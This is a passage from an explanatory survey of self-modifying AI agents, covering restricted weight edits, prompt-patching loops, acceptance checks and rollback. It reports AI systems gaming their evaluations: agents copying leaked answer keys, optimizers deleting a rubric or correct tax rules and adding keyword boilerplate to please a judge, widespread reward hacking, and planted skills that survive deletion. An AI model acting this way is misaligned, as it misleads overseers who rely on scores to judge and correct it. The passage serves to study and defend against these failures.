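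Smaller models did much worse with the same tools. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its changes only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not reveal a loss. Self-WSP's even smaller model avoided such a collapse in its best runs, probably because software, not the model, decided which edits to keep. Letting the model decide is risky even when the model is strong. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that frontier models could not yet tell an impossible weight edit from a hard one.

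### Limiting the result instead of the operation

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, also let a model, Qwen3.8-27B, write a program that builds its weight edit. Software ignores how the program works and checks the change it produces. For each matrix W and proposed change ΔW, the edit must satisfy

rank(ΔW) ≤ 64

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ ≤ 0.1

The rank is the number of independent directions in which the change acts. The bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The limit holds whatever the program does, so it avoids the weakness of PACE and HarnessFix, where a typed label can cover almost any code. It is practical here because software can measure the size of a change to a matrix, while there is no comparable measure of how much a change to an agent's control code matters.

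A limit on the size of a change still permits a wide range of changes. A matrix of a million weights, each of magnitude 0.02, has a norm of 20, so a 10% limit allows a change with a norm of up to 2. The program could alter every weight by 10%, or a single weight by 2, which is a hundred times its original size.

Several edits can also exceed the limits together, because software compares each edit with the current weights instead of the original ones. Five edits at the limit could change the weights by 61% of the original norm (1.1⁵ − 1 = 0.61), with a rank of up to 320. Repeated edits can't exceed Self-WSP's limit of 8 million changed weights in this way, because that limit always refers to the original model.

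In each of five rounds, the model wrote eight candidate edits, and software added the best one to the weights if it raised accuracy on 500 hidden problems. Accuracy on those problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. Accuracy on 500 other problems that the loop never used rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for that smaller gain. One accepted edit improved the hidden-problem score by only 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000.

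The Self-WSP paper argues that people can audit or revert each accepted edit, because the system stores both the program and the change. Reverting should work if the operator keeps the earlier weights, but subtracting the stored change may not restore them exactly, because the software rounds the weights after each edit. Auditing is harder, because a reviewer can confirm that an edit is small without learning what it does.

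Experiments with toy models show why the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) trained 12 tiny networks to choose between two community workshops. When the options conflicted, the networks always kept a promise to a smaller group instead of helping a larger one. One edit copied the weights for the question "which option helps more people?" over the weights for "which should the group choose?". The networks then chose the larger group in every conflict. Random edits of the same size to the same weights had this effect in 0.28% of conflicts.

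The networks answered factual questions perfectly before and after the edit, because the edit changed only the weights for the recommendation. An acceptance check that measured only factual accuracy would have missed a complete reversal of priorities. Ji's networks have separate weights for each question, which makes such an edit unusually easy, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in a real language model. But this result is the only evidence here about what a model chooses to do rather than how many problems it solves.

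The three systems differ in too many ways for their scores to show whether a list, free code or a limit on the result works best.

| | Ling and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Zhang and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| What the editor writes | One or two listed operations | Any Python that changes permitted weights | A program that builds the change |
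| Main limit on the result | At most 8 million changed weights | Three protected parts | Rank and size of each change |
| Who accepts the edit | Software | The model, after a test by software | Software |
| Best held-out gain | 11.8% → 62.2% (GSM8K) | 57.2% → 63.8% | 76.30% → 77.75% |

The larger models could also run their own experiments, and they started with far fewer unfinished answers to recover. A fair comparison would give one model the same tools, tests and number of attempts under each kind of restriction.

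Zhang and Li allow changes only to weight matrices. This restriction would have excluded the A_log values in Self-WSP's best proposal and the biases in Fan and colleagues' best edit, because both are short lists of numbers separate from the matrices. A limit on the result can therefore exclude the most useful change, just as an edit vocabulary can.

### Proposals that converge on a few templates

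A model's choices can also narrow when it has no list to choose from. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write templates for its own training. Each template described how to turn a passage into training data and specified settings such as the learning rate. Software trained a copy of the model on the resulting data, then tested it with questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. The researchers then trained the model to produce more templates like the successful ones.

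In one version, the model also saw an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. The archive started with examples written by people. Over five rounds, the average text similarity among the five templates in a round rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. Most of the final templates were instructions to paraphrase the passage in several formats and then list its implications, which combined the two best examples in the archive. Those two examples stayed the same throughout because none of the model's own templates did better.

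Without the archive, similarity rose from 0.79 to about 0.92, so training on past winners was enough to narrow the search. Showing examples seems to have narrowed it further. The archive did improve accuracy on new passages, which peaked at 45.1% with it and 28.7% without it, while the best human-written template started at 50.3%. The archive also helped the model recover from an early mistake, when too high a learning rate had cut accuracy to 4.4%.

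The free-form editors that mostly wrote tool wrappers had also narrowed their search, even though they had no list of permitted edits. Cheong and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty explicitly, which might improve the search but would also make the next edit harder for a reviewer to predict.

### When presentation decides the choice

A short list of permitted edits seems to make review easier because a reviewer can study them in advance. If the editor tends to pick whatever is listed first, the reviewer has even fewer edits to expect. With Self-WSP's ordered catalogue, a reviewer who studied only layer 0 would have covered most of the valid edits. But that concentration is specific to one model with one interface, and shuffling the catalogue removed it without changing which edits were permitted.

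A reviewer should therefore rely only on what software enforces. Suppose the refund agent's editor almost always adjusts the retry limit because that setting is listed first. Months of harmless edits would be little evidence that the editor will leave the verification switch on. If an engineer moved verification to the top of the list, the editor might start switching it off in response to the same timeouts. A safety case based on the editor's usual edits would then fail, but the preconditions that prevent double payments would still hold because they apply to every permitted edit, whatever the order.

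The order of the list needs the same protection as the list itself. In Self-WSP, the order within a layer depends on the tensors' names, so renaming a tensor could change which edits the model proposes. Designers could use the effect of order by putting low-risk edits first, but only in addition to enforced limits.

Shuffling is also an easy way to test an editor's diagnosis. Engineers can show the editor the same failure many times with the options in different orders. If its choice depends on an option's position instead of the option itself, the choice is not evidence about what went wrong, and software should not use it to decide which layer to open.

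## PROCTOR: small prompt patches and an unreliable score

An acceptance check protects an agent from bad edits only if its score reflects how well the agent does its job. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for reviewing contracts, checking legal compliance and rating code. In many of the tests, a language model judged whether an answer was right. Some new prompts scored better than the old ones but did the job no better, or did it worse. PROCTOR, the system Wahi now uses, restricts the edits and divides up the power to make them.

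### Separate roles for proposing, grading and applying

PROCTOR has four roles:

- The Critic reads the current prompt and the training cases it failed, and writes a diagnosis. It may not suggest new wording.
- The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a structured patch with a few edits.
- The Teacher grades the patch's text, for example on whether a new rule is general and whether the agent could follow it.
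- The Orchestrator runs the tests and is the only one that can change the prompt.

The harness gives the first three no tools and no view of the files, so they cannot apply a patch or look up a test answer. Only the Orchestrator therefore has to be trusted, and it is itself an agent.

Other recent systems split authority in similar ways. In *L3M* (2026), a framework for agents that extend themselves, a person's approval of a file covers only the exact contents they read, so any later edit cancels it. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system whose software stops the agents that propose programs from reading the evaluator's source code.

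Before the Teacher sees a patch, PROCTOR runs four mechanical checks.

| Check | Rejects a patch that |
|---|---|
| Example cap | Adds more than one example |
| Edit cap | Makes more than two edits to the instructions, or more than five if the Critic has asked for restructuring |
| Tool scan | Tells the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services |
| Format check | Makes the prompt unreadable to the software, or changes its declared task or output format |

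The Orchestrator applies a patch only if it passes all four checks and the Teacher approves it. It then reruns the training cases and keeps the patch only if

pass rate with the new prompt ≥ pass rate with the old prompt

The Teacher's approval of a patch is only advisory, because the patch can still fail the rerun, and a mechanical rejection is final. The rule also keeps patches that tie, so the prompt can change round after round with no measured benefit.

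After a rejection, the Optimizer can retry up to three times, with access to the earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that these retries may teach the Optimizer to get the Teacher's approval instead of improving the patch.

### A deleted rubric, an answer key and a wrong label

Wahi presents PROCTOR as both the source of all the observations and the response to them, so readers have to work out when each failure occurred from the description of that failure.

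One loop was meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The editor replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without the expected ratings, and the software that read its answers silently recorded each missing rating as a 3. Human ratings were closer to 3 than to the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore promoted the placeholder prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

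This happened in an early prototype, apparently before the mechanical checks existed. A cap on the number of edits might not have helped, since replacing a whole rubric can count as one edit. The format check probably would have helped, provided the placeholder also removed the output format. A vocabulary that could change only one rule at a time would have blocked this edit but not fixed the weakness behind it, because a single new rule telling the judge to give a 3 when in doubt could also have lowered the error without making the judge better at recognising good code. A more direct repair is for the software to count a missing rating as a failure.

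The second case involved no edit. In early tests, agents could read files in a workspace that held the results of previous runs. They found the expected answers there, copied them, and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract questions. With the old results deleted and the file tools removed, the same skill scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). The same thing happened on five other test suites, where agents scored 100% by copying answers and between 35.3% and 88.9% in clean runs.

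No edit vocabulary could have prevented this, because the agents cheated during the test and the prompt was not the cause. PROCTOR's tool scan would block a patch with instructions to look for files, but these agents looked for them without being instructed to. Isolating the test solved the problem. But the gap may slightly overstate the cheating, because removing the tools also made some honest work harder. In one clean run, four cases timed out after the agent followed a prompt instruction to open a file it could no longer reach.

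Wahi discovered the copying through a faulty test case whose expected answer labelled an ordinary full stop a serious contract violation. An agent would not give that answer without copying it, so a perfect score meant that the answer had leaked. PROCTOR now includes such impossible cases on purpose.

In the third case, the error was in the reference labels. A program converted human reviewers' comments into labels, and it marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain phrase was missing. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labeled compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked the report as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt to match the label.

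Wahi doesn't say when this failure happened, but PROCTOR's restrictions would not reliably prevent it. Deleting a rule is a small edit that adds no examples, mentions no tools and leaves the format unchanged. The Teacher might object, but the diagnosis it receives would identify the tax rules as the cause, and removing them would raise the score on the rerun. Excluding deletion from the vocabulary would not be enough either, because the editor could add an exception that made the rules useless. Putting the tax rules outside the editable text would have protected them, but someone would have had to decide beforehand that no test result should override them.

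### A permitted edit that flattered the judge

The clearest case of a legal edit exploiting a bad score involved a judge that favoured certain keywords when grading the agent's explanations. The optimizer added an instruction to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The patch was well formed, and an acceptance check based on that pass rate would have kept it.

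A person who read the new prompt could have noticed the trick, which is an advantage of editing text instead of weights. Biddulph and Carroll tested this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), using an optimizer that could rewrite prompts freely and three tasks whose scores rewarded bad behaviour. In one task, the model scored well by agreeing with delusional beliefs, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. The prompts that caused such behaviour often described it openly, and did so more often than the written reasoning of models trained on the same scores. Deleting those passages reduced the behaviour and raised performance on the intended task.

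This result matters for safety as well as task success, since encouraging delusions can harm users. But it came from free-form prompts, so the exploit was visible without an edit vocabulary. Biddulph and Carroll also told the deleting model exactly what to remove, and in most runs they had asked the optimizer to look for exploits. An unexpected exploit may be harder to recognise, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's removal of its log markers shows.

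A cap on the number of edits, like SkillOpt's edit budget, doesn't limit this kind of damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that a mathematical guarantee needs a limit on how much the agent's answers change. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. If the difference between the score and true quality always stays within a range of width M, the average difference can change by at most

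M × √(d / 2)

For example, with M = 1 and d = 0.02, the score can become at most 0.1 more misleading on average. The number of edits can't replace d, because two edits might change almost no answers or nearly all of them.

The same paper gives an example with five possible answers and no language model, in which the system starts with a true quality of 0.31. When the scoring flaw favoured answers that the system rarely gave, flexible optimization raised true quality to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 with further optimization. A method with a restricted range of changes ended at 0.60. But when the flaw favoured the system's most common answer, the restricted method raised the score from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality fell to 0.04. A restriction can thus keep an optimizer away from scoring errors far from where the system starts, but it doesn't protect against errors close to that point.

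### Thirteen rejections and reversions

Across about fifty rounds of prompt editing on ten test suites, Wahi logged 13 automatic interventions.

| Event | Count |
|---|---|
| A patch lowered the pass rate, so the system reversed it | 6 |
| A patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| A patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A patch replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible case by copying its answer | 1 |

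All six patches in the first row passed the mechanical checks and won the Teacher's approval, and only the rerun showed that they made the agent worse. One cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Those figures fit the smallest suite, which has nine cases, where they would mean a drop from eight correct answers to three.

Only three events in the log, all rejections by the tool scan, are clear examples of an edit restriction stopping something unwanted, though Wahi counts every event as a bad promotion that did not happen. The two patches with too many examples followed the Optimizer's instructions, which allowed three examples, while the check allowed only one. The placeholder is the gutted rubric from the early prototype, which the loop promoted until a person noticed. The copied answer concerned an agent under test, not a patch.

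The six reversions in the log are also only a minimum count of harmful patches, because they don't include those that raised the score. The keyword boilerplate and the deleted tax rules, for example, would both have looked like improvements in the rerun.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from one author, who worked with one family of models on internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The suites have between 9 and 100 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Seven of the ten suites have fewer than 20 cases, too few for PROCTOR to hold any out for testing. On the largest suite, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones, but the held-out gain is only two cases out of 19. Wahi reports no comparison between PROCTOR and a loop without its restrictions. The failures are good evidence of what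 can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does or how much PROCTOR helps. They concern task success and the reliability of the tests, and Wahi did not measure harm separately.

### Improving the score or hiding it

Wahi tried to improve the code-rating judge's score and tested it on 54 code directories. The judge matched the reference rating on 25 of them at first, and on 23 after four revisions of its rubric. When Wahi then changed the output format so that the judge had to write its reasoning before its rating, it matched on 28. This fits the pattern that a limit built into the software works better than a request in the prompt. However, the gain over the revised rubric is only five directories, and most of the reference ratings came from another model because human experts had rated only 15 of the directories.

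A loop like PROCTOR's uses nearly all of its computing on tests, and the resulting score may be wrong. In the one run with full records, the tests used about 45 million tokens, while the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on the same problem, in which agents wrote programs to play Atari games and also wrote the tests for those programs. In one version, the software let agents edit the tests only to make them stricter, which is effectively a typed restriction. On the game Breakout, four of the six models ended with worse programs under this rule than with no protection, even though their own tests gave scores of at least 0.89 out of 1. An agent can obey the rule by adding strict tests for situations that rarely come up in the game.

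Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit. The software played the old and new programs on games that the agent never saw, rejected clear regressions and told the agent only whether the edit was accepted. All six models did better with the audit than with no protection. Showing the agents the audit scores helped none of them and made results worse for five.

Much of the benefit may come from rollback rather than secrecy. In a smaller comparison, where each version got the same number of proposals, the average final game score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests were used to decide whether to keep the old program, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. The hidden audit also made mistakes, once accepting a program that scored higher on the audit (14.2 versus 12.7) but lower in the final evaluation (13.8 versus 17.6). *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026)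 cautions that passing such an audit doesn't prove steady improvement, particularly when the same hidden games are used to judge one proposal after another.

### How often optimization exploits a score

Wahi's catalogue lists the failures that one author happened to notice. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, has a much larger sample. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study with its methods. Despite the study's title, its agents improved code for separate tasks and did not edit themselves, so it shows how repeated optimization affects a score but not how self-modification does.

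Three language models worked on 43 tasks to speed up code for graphics processors and on 10 programming-contest problems, for 100 steps each. The models could see a public score but not a private one kept by the researchers. For the graphics tasks, the public score was the speed of one piece of code by itself, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with that code installed. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not.

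By this standard, 73.8% of the graphics results and 46.8% of the contest results counted as reward hacking. On the graphics tasks, the gap between public and private success grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The rates include failures that involved no cheating, such as code that really is faster but accounts for too little of the training time to matter. The results are still a reason to distrust an acceptance check that relies on the same visible score for many rounds.

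Asking the agents to check their own work for reward hacking gave mixed results. When they checked after every improvement in the public score, the reward hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on contest problems. Checking after a random 15% of steps helped on graphics tasks, but checking after 10% or 20% did not, so chance may explain part of the benefit.

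Free-form editing doesn't always make reward hacking worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, from the same company, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite a research agent's code for eight days. The system proposed 99 changes and kept seven, based on scores that the agent could not see while it worked. On graphics tasks that were not used to select the changes, the agent's rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. The drop is about nine of 38 tests in a single run, and the researchers could not tell which changes caused it. But no vocabulary restricted the changes, so the hidden scores are a more likely explanation than any limit on editing.

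The final agent also contained a patch for one task's private scoring script, which had crashed on every test whenever a single test failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch also shows that the agent's code could affect how the private score worked, and an edit with the same access could have hidden failures.

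## EvoUndo: accepted edits that could not be undone

Most systems are designed to undo a bad edit that gets past an acceptance check, and typed edits such as ANNEAL's are supposed to make this easy. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model that writes typed edits to a harness can also supply a working way to undo them. Of the edits that achieved their purpose, 41% had no working undo. The experiment measured whether a simulated harness returned to its earlier state, not whether any harm occurred. It bears on safety only indirectly, because rollback is a common safeguard.

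### Restoring a file and undoing an edit

Undoing the edit "set the retry limit to 3" requires a saved copy of the old value, because the edit doesn't contain it. The agent has also usually been running for a while by the time anyone wants to undo the edit. Suppose the invented refund agent works for a week with the new limit. During that week, an engineer adds a fraud threshold to the same settings file, and the agent saves a note that payments usually succeed on the third try. Restoring last week's file resets the retry limit, but it also erases the engineer's threshold and leaves the agent's note in place.

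In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) reproduced the loss of later work with small text files. An agent edited a file, someone else changed a different paragraph, and software then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the version saved before the agent's edit erased the later change in all four trials. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both changes affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

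Ready-made undo commands can also fail. In the version-control program Git, the documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress. When a colleague had made a later commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit and kept the agent's. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that exact restoration requires a full record of the old state, the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and that no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. A refund that has reached a customer can't be exactly undone because it doesn't meet the last requirement.

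Undo features in current products have similar gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rewind function in its coding agent Claude Code undoes changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands or, in most cases, by subagents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes rolling back stored information from rolling back half-finished workflows and outside effects such as payments. It describes rollback as the least developed capability.

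### The recoverability test

Sah and colleagues count an edit as recoverable only if its undo procedure works from many starting states, not just the one the model wrote it for. In one of their examples, an edit sets a harness's timeout to 60 seconds when it was previously 30.

1. Before the edit, a capture program saves what recovery will need: the value 30, and the fact that the setting existed.
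2. Software applies the edit. The harness now contains only the value 60. Software also records any resources that the edit opened, such as network connections.
3. A recovery program uses the changed harness and the saved information to rebuild the old state. Here it sets the timeout back to 30. If the setting had not existed before, it would have to delete it.
4. Software compares the result with the original state.

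If s is the original state, m the edit, w the capture program, r the record of new resources and u the recovery program, the test requires

u(m(s), w(s), r(s)) ≃ s

The symbol ≃ means that the two states match in everything the simulated harness represents, apart from incidental details such as file timestamps. A recovery program that always set the timeout to 30 would pass when the old timeout was 30 and fail when it was 10. A recovery program therefore has to succeed in all ten development states, whose results the model can see, and in at least 19 of the 20 states in each of two hidden sets. One hidden set contains unfamiliar structures, such as new groups of nested settings.

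The model also declares which parts of the harness its edit affects. Software compares this declaration with the changes it observes and rejects the edit if the model left anything out. In a separate test, the software caught all 300 omissions the researchers had planted.

This test starts recovery right after the edit, before the agent has done any work. Passing it shows that the edit can be undone, but not that anyone could undo what the agent later did because of it.

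### Working edits without a working undo

The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote one edit for each of 600 tasks, along with programs for capture and recovery. An edit "improved capability" if the harness afterwards met the task's condition, such as having a certain tool installed. Middleware here means a sequence of small programs that process each request in turn, and a listener is code that runs when a particular event occurs.

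| What the task changed | Worked and recoverable | Worked but not recoverable | Did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Tools | 38 | 47 | 15 |
| Middleware | 1 | 75 | 24 |
| Listeners | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Files and connections | 26 | 35 | 39 |
| Several parts at once | 29 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | 281 | 197 | 122 |

Edits to settings were as easy to reverse as advocates of typed edits assume. Edits to middleware were much harder to reverse because the order of middleware matters. If an edit inserts a rate limiter at the front of the sequence, the recovery program has to remove it and restore the old order. Both kinds of edit look equally tidy as typed records, so a reviewer couldn't tell from the format which would be hard to undo.

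Sah and colleagues then kept the 197 unrecoverable edits fixed and gave the model up to four attempts to repair their capture and recovery programs. They tried four kinds of feedback, from a general failure message to explicit hints, but none made any of the edits recoverable. Fresh attempts without feedback made six recoverable. Yet with the same kinds of feedback, the model had repaired 84% to 98% of 120 recovery programs that the researchers had broken on purpose. It could evidently use feedback when a correct repair was attainable.

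For most of the 197 edits, it was not. The model had to write its recovery programs in a small language that could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing rules, which decide where requests go. The language could not restore middleware, listeners, files or connections, and software rejected anything outside it.

The researchers confirmed this with a deterministic procedure that uses no language model. For each operation in an edit, it saves the value the operation will change and selects the matching inverse. It then runs the inverses in reverse order. The procedure recovered 48 of the 197 edits with the basic language and 191 with a richer language that covered the missing parts. The other six failed because of flaws in the procedure, such as confusing a tool's name with its identifier.

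### Better feedback and a richer language

The model failed on all 48 edits that the basic language could undo, so missing operations can't explain those failures. The original feedback contained only the name of the affected part of the harness and a notice that recovery was incomplete. More detailed feedback added the exact address of each item that was still wrong, such as one tool's entry in the list of tools. It also included the order of the edit's effects and the number of remaining differences.

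| Feedback | Recovery language | Rescued of the 48 that the basic language could undo | Rescued of the 143 that needed the richer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Basic | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | Basic | 38 | 0 |
| Coarse | Richer | 38 | 142 |
| Detailed | Richer | 34 | 133 |

With the basic language, detailed feedback raised the number of rescued edits from 0 to 38 of 48. An earlier abstract of *EvoUndo* credited this gain to the exact addresses in the feedback, but the later version acknowledges that the experiment didn't test the addresses separately from the rest of the feedback. The richer language rescued just as many of these edits with only coarse feedback. The experiment doesn't show why the extra operations helped with edits that shouldn't have needed them.

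With the richer language, detailed feedback made gpt-oss-120b slightly worse, partly because the model sometimes ran the recovery steps in the wrong order. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 96 of the edits with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, this drop did not recur, but the two main effects did. Detailed feedback raised Qwen's rescues from 3 to 26 of 48 with the basic language, and the richer language raised them from 0 to 18 of 48 edits that needed it. Recovery therefore requires a language that can express the inverse, but a weaker model may still fail to find that inverse.

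### Synthetic harnesses and simple backups

The 41% figure comes from one model on one artificial benchmark. The harnesses are tiny simulations with no outside services, averaging little more than a kilobyte in one of the experiments. The figure also depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since a benchmark made up only of settings would have produced no unrecoverable edits, while almost all edits would have been unrecoverable in one made up only of middleware.

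The deterministic procedure had advantages that the model lacked, including access to the original state and the test states, and its failure in a given language doesn't prove that recovery is impossible there. Still, its method is ordinary bookkeeping, and its results stayed the same across ten new sets of test states. This is good evidence for typed edits, because software can derive an undo procedure much more easily from a list of known operations than from arbitrary code.

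The model's rescue rate was much lower on new tasks. With coarse feedback and the richer language, 461 of the original 600 tasks (77%) ended with a working, recoverable edit. On 300 new tasks, again with ten development states, 126 (42%) passed. Stricter testing can also reject good programs. With two development states, 17% of the programs that passed later failed on 100 hidden states. With twenty, none did, but the test rejected 47 programs that met the hidden standard. A program that works in 96% of states has only a 44% chance of passing twenty independent tests (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44).

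Simple backups also did better than the model. In another experiment on 300 tasks, Sah and colleagues made a legitimate change after each edit and then tried to undo only the original edit.

| Undo method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole harness | 0% | 0% |
| Restore only the values the edit touched | 100% | 53% |
| Run the model's recovery program | 81% | 44% |

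On every task where the model's program succeeded, at least one other method did too. The researchers suggest that such programs may be useful where software cannot save and restore the old values directly, but they have not shown this. Even the best method failed almost half the time when both changes affected the same part, for example when each inserted an item into the same sequence. Self-modifying agents often edit the same prompt or tool repeatedly, so their changes probably become harder to undo cleanly as edits build up.

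### Building the inverse into each operation

An edit vocabulary should therefore pair every operation with an inverse and keep an exact record of what each edit touched. Ordinary software can do much of this without relying on the model that proposes the edit. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work on the same live software, builds the inverse into every tool. Each tool saves what an undo would need before making the change, and includes a separate script for reversing it. A tool that deletes a database must copy the contents first, because nothing can reconstruct them afterwards.

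A model can still help write these tools in advance. In a test on 71 cloud-maintenance tasks, a separate tool-building agent produced 12 tools that could change the system, each with a working reversal script. Payments and external emails have no such script. *CoAgent* labels them unrecoverable and delays them until every agent earlier in its fixed order has finished. An edit vocabulary could use the same label to send irreversible edits to a person.

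An inverse can also be dangerous even when it restores the old value exactly. Suppose the refund agent starts with three retries and verification on. One edit lowers the retry limit to 0, and a later edit switches verification off, which is safe without retries. If someone then undoes only the first edit, the agent has three retries and no verification, so it can pay customers twice. Each forward edit met its precondition, but the undo bypassed the rule that the limit may rise only while verification is on. Software must therefore check an undo against the same invariants as any other edit.

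### Skills that outlast their source

A text edit is harder to undo once the agent has drawn on the edited text to write more text. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that referred to its existing skills as it wrote new ones after each of five rounds of command-line tasks. Its success rate on 50 tasks peaked at 62.3% in the third round, when it had 105 skills, and fell to 50.0% by the fifth, when it had 179.

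The researchers then deleted eight skills they had identified as harmful, which recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Deleting every skill derived from those eight as well recovered 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving Git conflicts had led to two others, for merging and for rebasing (moving changes onto a different starting point). Both remained after the original was deleted, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

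An operator who had saved the third-round skills could restore them and get back the agent that scored 62.3% on task success, but would lose everything it had learned since. Shang and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the damage irreversible, though it is difficult to remove the bad influence while keeping the rest. The sizes of the partial recoveries are also uncertain, since the margins of error on each round's task-success score span about 30 points. The researchers' remedy is to test skills, alone and in combination, before the agent can use them. With these checks, task success rose to 72% with only 37 skills.

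Some evidence suggests that harmful behaviour persists in the same way. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites the SkillJack study, in which attackers plant false records that an agent turns into skills. Of the attacks that worked through skills, 80% still worked after the original records were deleted. Wei and colleagues therefore say that recovery has to cover derived skills, memory and caches as well as code.

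A typed operation for creating skills could help by having software record which existing skills the editor could see at the time. According to Shang and colleagues, current skill libraries don't keep this information. With that record, an operator who removed a faulty skill would at least know which others to examine. But the list could be long, because an editor may see the whole library each time it writes a skill, and the record wouldn't show which skills had inherited the fault.

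Sometimes the right repair is to write a new value rather than restore an old one. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose memory wrongly lists a shared branch as unprotected. Blocking the agent's attempt to overwrite the branch prevents the immediate damage, but the false record can mislead the agent again on the next task. The StateWise system checks such records against the live project or asks the developer, then corrects them before the agent acts. On 150 coding cases with corrupted records, the agent acted correctly in 93.3% with the system, compared with 38.7% alone, and took no unsafe actions with it. A record can also become false without any faulty edit, because the project has changed, and restoring an earlier version of the agent's memory would then bring the error back.

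## MOSS, Ouroboros and the Infinity Machine: free code edits behind protected boundaries

MOSS, Ouroboros, the Infinity Machine and Agentic Harness Engineering, all from 2026, let their editors write any code within a large editable area instead of limiting them to a list of permitted edits. Software protects what lies outside that area, such as the evaluator, the spending limit or the stop command. The main argument for this design is that any fixed list will omit repairs that a working system needs.

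### Failures that text cannot reach

MOSS repairs OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that serves people through Slack, Discord and other channels. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, point out that comparable self-improving assistants edit only text, such as skills, prompts, memory and workflow descriptions. Text influences the language model's decisions, but much of an assistant's behaviour comes from code that runs before or after the model. This code routes each message to a conversation, runs small programs called hooks in a set order, and tracks the state of each session. If two hooks run in the wrong order, rewording the prompt will not fix the order. Cai and colleagues expect such failures to become more common as harnesses grow.

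They describe source code as a strict superset of every narrower medium. A code edit can do everything a prompt edit can, including inserting the same words into the prompt, and more. They also claim that code takes effect whether or not the model reads and obeys it, and that it doesn't lose force as instructions pile up. HarnessX's telecom tasks support the last claim, because compliance there fell as the editor added reminders, then recovered after a structural change.

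### From a failed conversation to a new version

MOSS works through four main steps:

1. **Evidence.** Software regularly scans recent conversations, and a model picks out the parts where the assistant did badly. Users can also flag a bad reply. By default, a batch closes when it holds eight such parts.
2. **Code change.** A separate coding agent, such as Claude Code, locates the fault, writes a plan and changes the source code. It also reviews the plan and the finished code in separate stages. Fixed software controls the order of the stages.
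3. **Replay.** Software builds the new version and runs it several times on the batch's tasks, in throwaway containers isolated from the live system. A model then rates four to seven aspects of each result, from "missing" to "strong".
4. **Consent.** The user must authorise the new version before software installs it. Software then monitors it for up to 90 seconds and restores the last good version unless the new one passes three rounds of health checks in a row.

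The health checks establish only that the assistant is running, not that it behaves well. MOSS can also request consent without having fixed the problem, because it stops and offers its best version when several rounds bring no improvement.

Cai and colleagues tested MOSS on two office tasks, finding support tickets that had missed their deadlines and tracing failures in a restocking system, each in Chinese and English. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the assistant's model, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 out of 1. The same four tasks served as the failures to repair and as the final test, so the result doesn't show how the change affected anything else. On the restocking task, the new version averaged 0.90 in English but 0.46 in Chinese, and the English score was the only one of the four above the pass mark of 0.75. An automatic reply stood in for the user's consent, so the experiment did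 not test the step that gives a person control.

### Whether the argument defeats typed vocabularies

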